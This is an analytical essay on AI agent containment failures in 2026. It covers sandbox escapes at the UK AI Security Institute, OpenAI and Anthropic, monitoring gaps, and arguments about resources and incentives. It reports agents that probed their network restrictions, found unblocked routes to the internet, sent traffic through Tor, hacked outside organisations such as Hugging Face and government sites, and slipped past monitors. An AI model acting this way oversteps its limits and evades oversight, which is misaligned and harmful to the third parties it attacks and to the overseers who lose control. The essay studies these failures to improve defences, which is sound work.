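On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began to read the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier, on 25 July. It might have gone unnoticed for longer if the agent had sent everything over ordinary web connections instead of using Tor.

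The agents' instructions were another weak control. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the practice networks as permitted targets and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. In July, Anthropic claimed that Claude would probably not have gone online in Irregular's tests if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt partly did this, and agents still attacked outsiders. A more explicit prohibition might have worked better, but nobody has shown that it would.

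Some prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and OpenAI's experience with tasks that no model had solved supports this. But task difficulty is only part of the explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI knew that the network was unrestricted and relied on the models' training, wrongly assuming that models trained to behave well did not need to be told to leave real people alone. The case is therefore not a boundary failure, but it is not quite an open boundary either. Willison was surprised that there were no network restrictions at all, but thought the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off.

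AISI is adding detailed network rules to its cyber ranges and now requires staff to justify internet access rather than grant it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and is checking that each task has a permitted solution. It has begun to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

### A failure without a product to sell

AISI does not sell models or compete to release them, yet it made much the same choices as OpenAI. It gave agents a route to the internet, removed their usual safeguards and had no monitoring designed for the test. Such failures can therefore happen without a profit motive. Profit could still have had an indirect influence, because AISI describes its configuration as common practice in evaluating advanced models, and companies in a hurry may have helped establish that practice.

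The institute blames its own misjudgement. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It does not mention a deadline or a shortage of staff. A launch date is an unlikely cause, because the exercise compared two test ranges and was not clearing a model for release. Understaffing is harder to rule out, since either overwork or complacency would make a team slow to revisit an old decision.

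AISI also had something to gain from the open internet connection. A test fails if it understates what a model can do, so evaluators have a professional reason to prefer realism to isolation even when no money is involved. Irregular and the developers' own testers would have the same reason, alongside any commercial pressure.

The institute differs more clearly from the companies in what happened after the test began. It discovered the activity itself within three days and published a report a week later with the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection. Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had the story. Profit may therefore affect how organisations disclose failures more than how they design tests. But Anthropic also has products to protect, and it published its first three incidents within a week of finding them. AISI had less to lose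 by publishing, because its job is to find dangerous behaviour in models and the report, though embarrassing, showed that it had found some.

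## After the repairs: August to November 2026

After the disclosures of July and August, AI developers stopped some work to repair their test environments. If the earlier failures came mainly from neglect, similar failures should have become rarer once senior people paid attention. Much of the evidence is OpenAI's account of itself, because OpenAI has published the most about this period.

### OpenAI's plan

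Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The company was responding both to the intrusion and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules class as critical.

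The technical report of 26 August contains a longer-term plan covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The security part assumes that agents may take over any single job, service or machine, including through unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore wants two separate layers of network control around risky jobs, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, and wants to prevent jobs from changing their own network rules.

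In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing capacity needed to run the monitored models.

The alignment part extends training against unsafe behaviour and sets thresholds for intervening in a training run. The incident-response part is supposed to settle who can pause a job, isolate a system or approve a restart. That addresses the mistake of 7 July, when the leaders responsible for the response did not know what other staff had seen.

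Much of this work was unfinished. Under "Changes made" headings, OpenAI wrote that it was still developing a tool to stop evaluations across the company and a way to end them automatically if nobody answered an alert.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the July intrusion, called relying on better sandboxes alone a "losing battle". She reasoned that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they have the same motivation. OpenAI partly accepts this, since its plan includes alignment, but its next failure involved both an unwanted tendency in the model and a gap in the network controls.

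### The escape of 20 September

On Sunday 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) is the fullest press account and quotes OpenAI's report at length. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it guessed which public benchmark the task came from, found the benchmark in the stored copy and searched it for the answer.

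The agent then began to test its network access. OpenAI's controls blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent found an indirect route the controls did not cover. It checked the route with a trivial question, then sent 18 others. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

This was partly a boundary failure, because the agent ran into working restrictions and kept looking until it got past them. But a configuration error had already left open the route it used, so it did not need to break any software. OpenAI could have found the error by testing its own network.

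In August, OpenAI said it had designed its new controls so that compromising one job or service would not give access to the internet. In September, a single gap was enough to give a run that access. Either this run lacked the second layer of protection or both layers had the same gap. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, judged that the upgrades made after July were insufficient, which is clearly right for this run.

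Detection had improved considerably since July, when none of OpenAI's alerts had come from the intrusion into Hugging Face. The monitor caught the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

Stopping the agent took much longer. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it did not, they were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. That was faster than the five and a half hours it took on 19 July, but OpenAI's new rule allows only half an hour for its most serious alerts. The alert came on a weekend, like the three in June and July.

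OpenAI had justified the run with a safety case, a written argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet "and that monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". The first assumption was false. The second looks doubtful, because OpenAI's later review found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and the monitor had rated some of these cases as less severe than they were. Mediafax adds that some alerts were misread. When an agent did not get the information it requested, this was taken as a sign that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had left the sandbox and a request can leak data without bringing back a useful reply.

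According to OpenAI, the reward system in this run already penalised such behaviour correctly, but the agent did it anyway. This shows that a correct penalty cannot replace a working network restriction while the model is still learning. Alignment training could still help, since a penalty may need many repetitions to change a model's habits.

### The second pause

OpenAI stopped the affected run and abandoned training that model. It then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer.

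The pause ended on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it lasted 11 days, a figure that counts from the escape. The wider pause lasted about six days from its announcement.

OpenAI closed the gap with blocks at two independent layers, either of which should prevent the same escape on its own. It also limited which outside domains the environment could look up and began adding detectors for unusual requests. When training resumed, the most advanced models no longer had access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls the replacement "an offline world".

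Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the strengthened environment. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. They used previously unknown software flaws and errors in how OpenAI had configured its services. OpenAI says it repaired the problems they found.

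OpenAI made the configuration errors itself, but one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An operator who installed every official update would still have had the flaw.

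This was a much better way to restart than in July, when OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about and resumed its hacking tests within two days. But OpenAI concluded only that the search had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitoring. There could still be difficult routes, and easy ones that the monitoring would detect. An easy route that sets off an alarm is tolerable only if somebody stops the agent in time, which had not happened in September. The search also found several new ways out in a short time, so it would be surprising if none remained.

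### Anthropic's measures and its November test

In a 31 August post, Anthropic reported that it had halted and then resumed external hacking evaluations, paused some of its riskier training environments, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

In November, Anthropic published results from a test called Siren, which measures how often its models try to leave a sandbox. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, describes more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 environments, from light process restrictions to containers and small virtual machines. The models ran without the standard safeguards in Anthropic's products. The test distinguished reaching something outside the sandbox from then misusing it.

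The newer models, the Claude 5.5 series and Claude Mythos 5.2, went outside their permitted limits in 21 to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6%. Two older models had far higher misuse rates: 25.8% for Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package on PyPI, and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. If the figures are right, Anthropic greatly reduced misuse within a few months, but its models still often exceeded their limits.

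Explicit guardrails, which appear to be clear instructions about what was off limits, cut the attempts by 68 to 96%. Anthropic claimed in July that a clearer prompt would probably have kept Claude offline in Irregular's tests, and this result is the first substantial evidence for that claim. It is also evidence against relying on a prompt, because a 68% reduction from the highest rate would still leave attempts in about 10% of scenarios. At that rate, a developer running thousands of agents would see hundreds of attempts.

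Anthropic also replayed the recorded cases of misuse to test a monitor that examines each action before it happens. The monitor blocked the first offending command in 96 to 100% of these cases. But a replay cannot show what the agent would have tried next, and many agents respond to a refusal by looking for a workaround.

These numbers need some caution because Cross's second-hand account uses terms loosely. Cross first calls the models "well-constrained", then explains that the highest rates came from runs without the usual safeguards. Cross also equates reaching outside a sandbox with attempting to escape from it. An agent that tries a connection and finds it open has done something less serious than one that attacks the software confining it, and the headline figure of 32% may include both.

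### New failures and old ones discovered late

In late September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations about agents that had bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. By 2 October, the number was above 100, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). The number rose because OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, which it expected to take months, and notifying organisations as it found past cases. Some agents had used exposed passwords, while others had got around paywalls or reached parts of websites meant for internal use.

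In one of the older cases, on 18 June, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal and opened private files as well as public ones. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI found the case on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian government 30 days later.

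The incidents on US government websites also happened in the summer. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that software developers use to obtain government data, though they gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it.

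METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found weaknesses in the July version of OpenAI's monitoring system that agents could have used to evade it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Reports in October about agents evading the monitoring concerned these weaknesses.

| What became public | When it happened | When somebody found it | New since the August repairs? |
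|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | No |
| Entry to the Australian health portal | 18 June | 11 August | No |
| Agents on US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | Probably not |
| Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | By 21 July | 21 July to 11 August | No |
| Escape from a training run | 20 September | About 15 minutes later | Yes |
| Similar escapes found on review | Unknown | After 20 September | Unknown |

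Only one of these is certainly a new failure. Much of the autumn's news was about events in the spring and summer, so counting by publication date would make it look as if containment had deteriorated sharply in the autumn.

Better monitoring can raise the number of known breakouts even as the actual number falls. Suppose a developer's agents break out 20 times a month and the developer notices 10% of the cases, or two. After repairs, the agents break out 10 times a month, but the developer has improved its monitoring and notices 60%, so it now knows of six.

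Delays in finding incidents have the opposite effect on the most recent months, making them look better than they were until reviewers examine them. If an escape happened in October and OpenAI took as long to find it as it took to find the Australian case, it would come to light in late November or December. Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to find.

The pauses also distort the count. OpenAI blocked the hacking test behind the July intrusion and stopped much of its riskiest work for parts of the late summer and autumn, so it would have had fewer escapes even if its sandboxes had been no better. A fair comparison would divide the number of escapes by the number of runs. Anthropic's figures for its first review allow this calculation. Calculating a rate for OpenAI from the number of organisations it has notified would also require the number of runs it has searched.

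The count also omits some activity. METR and Redwood Research estimated that only about 75 to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring at the time, which should make later counts more complete but harder to compare with earlier ones.

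A fixed test such as Siren avoids most of these problems because every model faces the same scenarios and the testers check every result. But it measures what models do in artificial environments, so it cannot detect that an engineer has left a real network open.

The September escape shows that money and attention did not end the failures at OpenAI within two months. That one escape cannot establish whether the failures became less frequent, and too little time has passed since the October restart to judge the later repairs. If serious escapes happened at random, once every two months on average, the chance of seeing none in October and November would be about 37% even without any improvement.

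## The explanation from limited resources

The escape at OpenAI on 20 September came two months after the company began to tighten its controls and slow its research. Perhaps even an organisation that wants containment finds it hard to achieve. Strong isolation needs specialists, who are scarce and have to keep rechecking systems that other engineers change every week. Thousands of agents running in parallel produce more records than people can read. Isolation and monitoring take time and computing capacity away from research. The models also improve faster than anyone can rebuild the environments around them.

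These shortages make one another worse. A small team could eventually secure an unchanging environment, but it may never finish if its colleagues keep changing the environment. A stronger model may then find a gap that its predecessor missed. On this account, the people in charge took containment seriously but lacked the resources to achieve it.

### Specialists and changing systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have described their incidents at length but have not said how many people worked on containment beforehand, so the evidence on staffing is indirect. The best evidence is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that existing monitoring could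 not handle, and new infrastructure kept appearing. Anthropic acted on this judgement more than three months before it knew of any of its incidents, so the judgement is unlikely to be an excuse invented afterwards.

Anthropic also had too few people to check its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns. By spring, it was producing them faster than it could vet them. Software flagged the suspect ones, but a person had to judge each case, and problems arrived faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April, Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Many of the flaws were broken tasks or rewards for cheating rather than security gaps, but they still matter for containment because, at OpenAI, agents with tasks they could not solve were the most likely to probe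 the sandbox.

OpenAI's technical report describes a similar problem with networks. Gaps often appear through human error, through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or because an engineer does not realise that a system matters to security. A sandbox that passes its tests may therefore have a gap a few days later.

AI may relieve part of this shortage. In the October updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports that an automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons against its biological-weapons filters. The attacker took one or two days, compared with weeks to months for the human contest. These tests targeted filters rather than sandboxes, but OpenAI's agents also found several ways out of its strengthened environment before the October restart. Engineers still have to fix the flaws that AI finds without disrupting research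 that depends on the same systems.

### More records than people can read

One person spending ten minutes on each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would need about 23,500 hours, or 13 working years. At one minute each, the 481 million transcripts in its later search would take about 4,500 working years. Outside investigators at OpenAI had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, and relied heavily on AI to read them, according to Axios. The backlog has since grown: Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

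Even organisations with enough money cannot always get the right tool in time. When commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, its engineers used GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted cyber defenders.

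The limit on how much people can read does not explain why the developers' software missed so much. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of its review. Before July, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar objects that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

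OpenAI estimates that its new system, which automatically examines models' reasoning and actions, needs about 20% as much computing capacity as the work it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, a developer with a fixed number of chips would have to give up about a sixth of the monitored work. Anthropic expects better monitoring to become harder to achieve as models advance. But recording the addresses a machine contacts takes far less computing capacity, and it would have exposed the open connections in Irregular's tests.

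### What isolation costs

Start-up time is a weak reason to avoid virtual machines. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) says, without measuring it, that they often take tens of seconds to start, while *Tracekit Box* puts small ones in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Even 30 seconds adds only 0.3% to a three-hour run. The delay matters more if a system prepares a fresh environment for each command. Yan's sandbox copies the project folder before a risky command so that it can undo any damage. This lengthened a package installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%, although Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%. Over 200 such commands, the delay would total about six minutes.

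Access to AI chips is a problem for only some agents. The model normally runs outside the sandbox, so a sandbox for ordinary coding needs no AI chip. Yan, for example, put the agent in a container and the model in a separate virtual machine with direct control of a graphics chip. An agent that trains other models needs chips inside its sandbox. A virtual machine can control a chip directly, but then other machines usually cannot use it, even while it is idle. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a figure for what this would cost across a large cluster.

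Moving existing work into stronger sandboxes appears to cost much more than running it there. On 20 July, OpenAI required every job in its research containers to use a microVM, which suggests that the technology was already available. Four weeks later, a significant number of jobs involving Astra had yet to be moved to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no figures.

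Anthropic has had similar trouble with a more ambitious project, a prototype of its main research systems on networks cut off from the outside. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It also postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September because it wanted to use the same resources for broader security improvements. By 19 October, it had built the prototype and put most of the effort into measuring how much such isolation would reduce productivity. It had given less attention to physical security, "in favor of other work".

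This is good evidence that even a rich developer has to choose between security projects. But isolating a whole company's research is far harder than isolating one hacking test, so Anthropic's doubts about the larger project cannot explain why its outside tests were online.

### Models that outpaced the defences

A gap that is harmless with one model can be dangerous with the next. AISI had accepted open internet access with earlier models and was slow to reconsider it, and OpenAI says it designed its package service around the threats it understood at the time. To avoid its failure, each organisation needed to notice that an old judgement no longer held, rather than build something new. Noticing this takes the attention of someone who understands both the model and the network.

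The general danger was already known, however. James Mickens, whose group published work on preventing sandbox escapes in 2025, told the Harvard Gazette that security researchers at Harvard had long urged stronger sandboxes. He thinks working out careful solutions conflicts with how fast the companies want to move.

If models improve faster than their defences, a developer can speed up the defences or slow down the models. OpenAI reports doing both. Its engineer Michael Dalton told the Black Hat conference on 5 August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic gave the same reason for pausing some AI training. It said the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI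 training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Both companies therefore treated the pace of research as something they could change. That weakens the claim that progress simply overtook them, because each developer largely controls how fast its own models improve. Slowing down still means giving up some research, and neither company has published how much.

### Money, expertise and time

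A shortage of money is not a credible explanation in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock market listings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and companies of that size can pay for microVMs, an offline package registry and monitoring of their riskiest tests.

The objection has less force against a shortage of expertise and tools, which takes time to fix even with more money. A new security engineer has to learn how the company's systems fit together before changing them safely, and a new monitor has to be tested on real activity. But the delay can be short. When Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on 23 July, they had no monitor that could block escape attempts before they ran, and by 31 August it had built and deployed one. More fundamental changes, such as running research on isolated networks,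 take much longer.

Time is different because an organisation can be short of it only relative to a deadline. Sometimes an outsider sets that deadline, as when Hugging Face had to respond at once because agents were already inside its systems. OpenAI faced no such emergency when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day after it rebuilt Artifactory. It could have taken another two weeks to investigate, and it later paused some training for that long.

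A manager who says there was no time to check a sandbox means that checking it would have delayed other work. The manager may be sincere, and the shortage is real for the engineer who has to meet the deadline. But whoever set the deadline decided that the other work mattered more. Explaining that decision means asking what the company would have lost by waiting, so the resource explanation becomes an explanation from incentives. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, describes one such incentive in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, where he says that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race".

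### What the reassigned engineers show

Anthropic began transferring about 150 product engineers in April, well before its incidents came to light. Researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic therefore had plenty of people capable of working on security once its leaders ranked it above new features. The results included removing unnecessary access to sensitive systems, blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and retiring shared internal services. Much of this work probably depends more on knowing the company's own systems than on rare skill in attacking virtual machines. Teams at OpenAI also set aside work that had previously ranked higher than security. After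 July, "numerous teams are dropping everything" to improve detection and prevention, Dalton said, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

The transfers do not prove that either company could have fixed everything earlier with little disruption. Anthropic's effort took two or three months and delayed its products. Anthropic also overlooked evaluations during the effort, especially those run by outside partners. The earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July was in April, the month the effort began. Adding another 150 engineers to the same tasks would not have closed that connection.

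Limited resources could still be the explanation if the scarcest people are the few who know which systems belong on the list. That is plausible for an obscure flaw in a package service, but less so for an internet connection in a hacking test, because checking for one is among the first things a security engineer would think of.

### Smaller developers and contractors

Money is more likely to be the limit for organisations without the income of OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose a start-up spends $500,000 a month on computing for its agents. Monitoring at OpenAI's estimated rate would cost another $100,000 a month, enough to employ several engineers. The start-up would also have to build or buy the monitor.

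Small organisations increasingly need such protection. News Anyway describes a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox's network restrictions. It did not break into anyone else's systems, because the answers it was looking for were freely available online. Anyone can download the model, so its users include people without security staff.

Evaluation contractors need skilled staff and strong isolation, and must pay for both from their fees. It is not publicly known whether Irregular was short of money. Anthropic now asks outside partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task has a solution and monitor every run continuously. It also recommends running the escape test inside a second sandbox. Anthropic does not say whether it will pay for the extra work,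 which would be hard to fit into Irregular's usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours.

A contractor can also be short of time because the developer sets the schedule. If the developer wants results within three days, a contractor that refuses risks losing the developer's business.

### What the explanation predicts

If resources were the main limit, failures should cluster where staff and tools are thinnest, and to a large extent they did. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on work it considered riskier than the evaluations behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's serious incidents happened in outside environments that its hardening effort had not covered. When Anthropic searched recent evaluations run in its own sandbox software, it found misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out to reach external systems.

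But coverage would also be thin in those places if managers had decided that protecting them was not worth the expense. Anthropic had more reason to protect its own systems than other people's. The cost of each missing measure helps to tell the explanations apart, because an organisation short of resources should still take the cheap precautions and omit the expensive ones.

| Missing measure | What it required | Does a shortage explain its absence? |
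|---|---|---|
| Connection test in Irregular's environments | Minutes of work | No |
| Longer delay before OpenAI's restart on 7 July | Postponed tests | Only a shortage of time |
| Stopping OpenAI's test on 27 June | Someone with authority who understood the alert | Partly, if expertise was short |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's hacking tests | Adapted software and more computing capacity | Partly |
| Automatic shutdown that worked in September | New tools, still in development in late August | Yes, in part |

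The resource explanation is most convincing for measures that required new engineering and least convincing for simple checks. It therefore explains more of the OpenAI case than of the incidents in Irregular's tests.

This explanation also predicts that extra funding alone should reduce failures, although the effect may take months if the money has to pay for training and new tools. The period since July is a poor test because OpenAI and Anthropic changed their staffing, schedules and rules at the same time. OpenAI's September escape happened despite the extra effort. Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing" across the industry.

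A better test would change only the amount spent. A developer could pay its contractor for all the checks that Anthropic now requests, while keeping the same turnaround time and the same rules about who can postpone a test. If escapes per thousand runs fell, money had been a limit. If they fell only after the developer also allowed more time, its own schedule had been the limit.

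## The explanation from organisational incentives

According to the incentive explanation, containment failed because the people who decided how much time to spend on checks gained more from speed than they stood to lose from a failure. A developer that cannot spare two weeks to check a sandbox has usually decided that something else is worth more. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer can care about safety and still work for an organisation that mainly rewards finishing the test.

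### Why speed can win

Competition makes every delay more damaging to a developer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure*, the leading AI developers believe they are in a race worth trillions of dollars, so they regard resources spent on keeping agents controllable as taken from the work that could win it. A developer that spends two weeks on checks may then lose its lead, besides paying two weeks of salaries. If every developer stopped for the same two weeks, none would lose its place. This may be one reason why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who often disagree about regulation, all called for slower development in September, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports.

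A developer keeps the benefit of a faster test but bears only part of the harm if the test goes wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a package registry for the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reported that the registry's maintainers had to close new registrations for four days. Reuters reported that investigators had found traces of OpenAI's agents on a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and on the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. People like these have little influence over how OpenAI runs its tests.

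A company's research team can point to a new model or a better score, but a security team succeeds when nothing happens, and it is hard to prove that its work was the reason. A manager who divides staff between the two sees the delay that a security check causes but not the intrusion it prevents. The same problem can affect the person who answers an alert, since stopping a test disrupts work immediately and letting it continue usually does no harm. This explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. Better evidence would have to come from the companies' own records of whom they promoted and why.

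Standards can also slip without competitive pressure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but each shuttle had returned safely, so engineers and managers gradually accepted it. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". Each decision to fly looked reasonable compared with the previous one, although the safe flights had not shown that the seals were sound.

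AI researchers are also used to seeing agents cheat on tests. In its August blog post, OpenAI traces this behaviour back about a decade, to an agent that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. Someone who sees these every week may regard a note left in a package store as one more oddity. Zvi Mowshowitz, author of the newsletter thezvi, wrote "We have become numb to all this" in response to problems that OpenAI disclosed in July.

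Normalisation may also explain why OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the June alert, but to show this, investigators would need to find earlier anomalies that the same staff had accepted. Normalisation fits the UK institute's case better than competition does, because the institute had no product to release and had carried over an old judgement that open internet access was safe enough.

### What a firm would choose to spend

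A simple model shows how a sensible firm can end up taking a risk that is too high for everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm spends c million dollars on containment, and that the probability of a serious failure is then 0.4e^(-c/10). If it spends nothing, the probability is 40%. A failure costs the firm itself $100 million in repairs, delays and lost business. The firm wants to keep the sum of its spending and its expected loss as low as possible:

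c + 100 × 0.4e^(-c/10)

The first million the firm spends lowers its expected loss by almost $4 million, and each further million lowers it by less. The firm stops when another million would lower the expected loss by only a million, which happens when 4e^(-c/10) = 1. It therefore spends 10 × ln 4, or about $14 million, and accepts a 10% risk.

If a failure also cost outsiders $400 million and the firm had to pay for this too, its total loss would be $500 million. It would then spend $10 million × ln 20, or about $30 million, and accept a 2% risk. The additional $16 million would reduce the expected damage to everyone from $50 million to $10 million, but a firm that pays only for its own losses has no financial reason to spend it.

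A firm with a hard budget of $8 million already wants to spend $14 million but cannot, so its risk is 18%. Making it liable for outsiders' losses would make it want to spend more, but it would still have only $8 million.

The same model can represent competition and misjudgement. If each million spent on containment also costs the firm a million in lost time, it spends only about $7 million and accepts a 20% risk. A firm that faces no such delay but believes the probability of failure is half what it is also spends $7 million. This second firm thinks the remaining risk is 10%, when it is 20%.

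| Firm's situation | Spending if it pays only its own loss | Risk | Spending if it pays for all damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other constraint | $14 million | 10% | $30 million | 2% |
| Hard budget of $8 million | $8 million | 18% | $8 million | 18% |
| Delay doubles the cost of containment | $7 million | 20% | $23 million | 4% |
| Firm thinks failure half as likely as it is | $7 million | 20% | $23 million | 4% |

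Each situation calls for a different remedy. A firm with too small a budget needs money or cheaper tools. A firm that ignores outsiders' losses needs to be made to pay for them. If the problem is competition, a rule that delays all competitors equally would help. A firm that misjudges its models needs better information about them. But a firm that fears delay and a firm that sincerely misjudges its models spend the same amount and run the same risk, so an outsider cannot tell from spending alone which is which.

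The model also counts against the incentive explanation in some cases, because it implies that even a firm that cares only about its own losses should take the easiest precautions. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular appears to have spent a few minutes checking whether the hacking tests were connected to the internet, and it is hard to see how either company gained by skipping that check. Confusion about whose job it was, or a habit of trusting the setup, explains this better than a calculated risk. Incentives better explain why companies skipped precautions that would have delayed work, such as a longer stop before OpenAI restarted its tests in July.

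### Weak sandboxes, working culture and alignment

Security specialists mostly blamed the sandbox. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped the same way and hacked most networks. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying, "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes."

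Ptacek wrote this about five weeks before OpenAI's technical report, which only partly supports him. OpenAI had relied on one package service to keep its agents off the internet. But the agents got through that service using previously unknown flaws, then found more in Hugging Face's software. Finding new flaws is harder than exploiting a known mistake. Researchers could test Ptacek's claim by putting a 2025 model in a copy of the same environment. If it failed to escape, the strength of the newer models would matter more than he allows.

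The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a position between the security specialists and the researchers who see an alignment crisis. In a September essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that OpenAI did not use known methods of control, meaning restrictions and checks outside the model. They argue that these methods would have prevented the intrusion, as would existing norms for how organisations govern themselves.

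Kapoor and Narayanan think old security methods are not enough and expect more capable agents to need better ones. They want investment in research, in turning that research into usable tools, and in organisational changes that make companies adopt the tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see governance standards as a way to end the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. They therefore treat the problem as partly one of resources and partly one of incentives, since a tool that nobody adopts suggests that staff had little reason to adopt it.

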